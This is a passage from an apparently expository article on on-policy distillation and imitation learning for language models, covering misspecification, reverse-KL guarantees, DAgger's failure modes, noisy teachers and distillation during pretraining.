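Misspecification can also leave too little usable information in the recordings, even when each output is a single step. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by a clever shortcut in 99% of its answers and by a long routine method in the rest, and the student can manage only the routine method. The student can then use about ten of every thousand recordings. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows in inverse proportion to the share the student can use. A student that tries the routine method itself can learn from the teacher's scores, provided the teacher scores that method above the student's wrong answers. Teachers differ in this respect. The same student's average on two AIME tests rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one 7-billion-parameter teacher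 and to 27.1% with another.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, question whether the student has to write the training text. They measure success by reverse KL and allow for misspecification. If the teacher provides all its next-token probabilities, the best possible guarantees are of the same order for teacher-written and student-written text. If it provides only the probability of the token that occurred, student-written text can require far more runs than teacher-written text. The teacher's own text shows which tokens it assigns high probability, but the student may never write those tokens and so never receive feedback on them. Most implementations of on-policy distillation use this weaker feedback.

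The two results are compatible because, in the routine-method example, even the best student has a reverse KL of ln 100 (about 4.6), and the guarantee allows a multiple of that.

### When the wrong states guide training

Liu and colleagues also prove that objectives like DAgger's can settle on a poor policy. In a simpler example, a run has ten steps, and the expert takes the main road at the first. Student A takes the main road 99% of the time and makes no mistakes there, but on the side road it would be wrong at all nine remaining steps. Student B always takes the side road and makes no mistakes after that.

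| Expected mistakes per run | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| In its own runs | 0.1 | 1 |
| In B's runs | 9.01 | 1 |

If training starts with B, the data come from the side road, where A looks nine times worse, so the trainer keeps B in every round. Starting from the expert's recordings, as DAgger usually does, would avoid this problem here. Liu and colleagues solve it more generally by giving less weight to states that the candidate would seldom reach. Student A reaches the side road in 1% of its runs, so its nine mistakes there count as 0.09. Its total falls to 0.1, and the trainer selects it.

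DAgger's theorem still holds here, because ε_N is measured on the states visited during training, and B is the best policy in those states. Li and Zhang's work on agnostic interactive imitation, which allows for an expert outside the class, uses a similar comparison. Small regret in either setting does not show that the learner is close to the policy that would do best in the states that it would itself visit.

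### Noise in the expert and in training

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, doubt that misspecification fully explains the gains, since developers also report them when student and teacher share an architecture. They suggest that the teacher is noisy. At each step, it acts as a good expert would with probability 1 − η and otherwise makes a random error. The student's goal is to match the good expert.

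An error in a recording changes everything after it, so only recordings without errors show the good expert's full path. With an error rate of η per step over T steps, their share is (1 − η)^T, the formula from LeCun's argument. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows at the corresponding exponential rate. A learner that follows its own path and queries the expert at every step avoids this exponential growth, because an error in one answer does not affect the next state. The number of runs it needs grows no faster than T², and for a deterministic expert with limited noise it need not grow with T at all.

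Their experiments support the idea only for heavy noise. A small transformer had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from a teacher that made an error at each token with probability 0.2. Fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both failed, even after a million interactions. A version of on-policy distillation in which the student decodes greedily reached perfect accuracy, because greedy decoding keeps the noise out of the student's prefixes. With a noise-free teacher, fine-tuning learned fastest. On school mathematics problems, the noisy teacher got every answer wrong because it sampled at a temperature of 4, which is far higher than in normal use.

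Training can add noise even when teacher and student are identical. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on its own samples, its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. The log loss pushes up the probability of each sampled token even when the model's probabilities are already right, and these pushes cancel only on average. In on-policy distillation, the push is proportional to ln π − ln π*, which is zero at every token once the models agree. Training on the teacher's full probabilities over teacher-written text would also remove this noise, so the benefit here comes from richer feedback and not from the student's own states. The size of the benefit may depend on the settings, since Zhang and colleagues saw only minor forgetting with either method when the student could represent the teacher.

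Recoverability explains the kart and Mario results well, because the learners visibly lacked the skill of getting back on course. For language models, misspecification fits the controlled comparisons better. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* also supports misspecification. It proves that a learner that can query the expert needs to represent only the expert's value function (the expected future reward of each action), not its policy. In small control tasks, the paper's method beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. A gain that grows with output length while teacher, student and feedback stay the same would be a clear sign of compounding error.

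### Pretraining has no expert to ask

Pretraining on human text cannot use DAgger directly, because the people who wrote the text are not available to continue a model's half-finished paragraph, and the recorded next word follows a different prefix. Developers therefore use substitutes for the writers, each of which has some knowledge that the model lacks.

The simplest source of feedback on a model's own outputs is another model. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026) starts from selected positions in a corpus and has the student continue the text. At each step, a frozen teacher scores the student's 16 most probable tokens. This trains the student on states it reaches itself and requires no task or reward, but when a prefix is unusual, the teacher's scores are extrapolated from the text it was trained on.

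Distillation from an earlier version of a model can restore skills the model lost in further training. Thinking Machines trained an assistant on company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original assistant then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

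A model can teach itself if it has more information as teacher than as student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which the model rescores its own attempt with extra context, such as a correct solution, and then learns to do as well without it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher that may be weaker than the student. The student is trained on how reinforcement learning changed the teacher's probabilities, so it can learn from the teacher's improvement without copying its overall level of performance.
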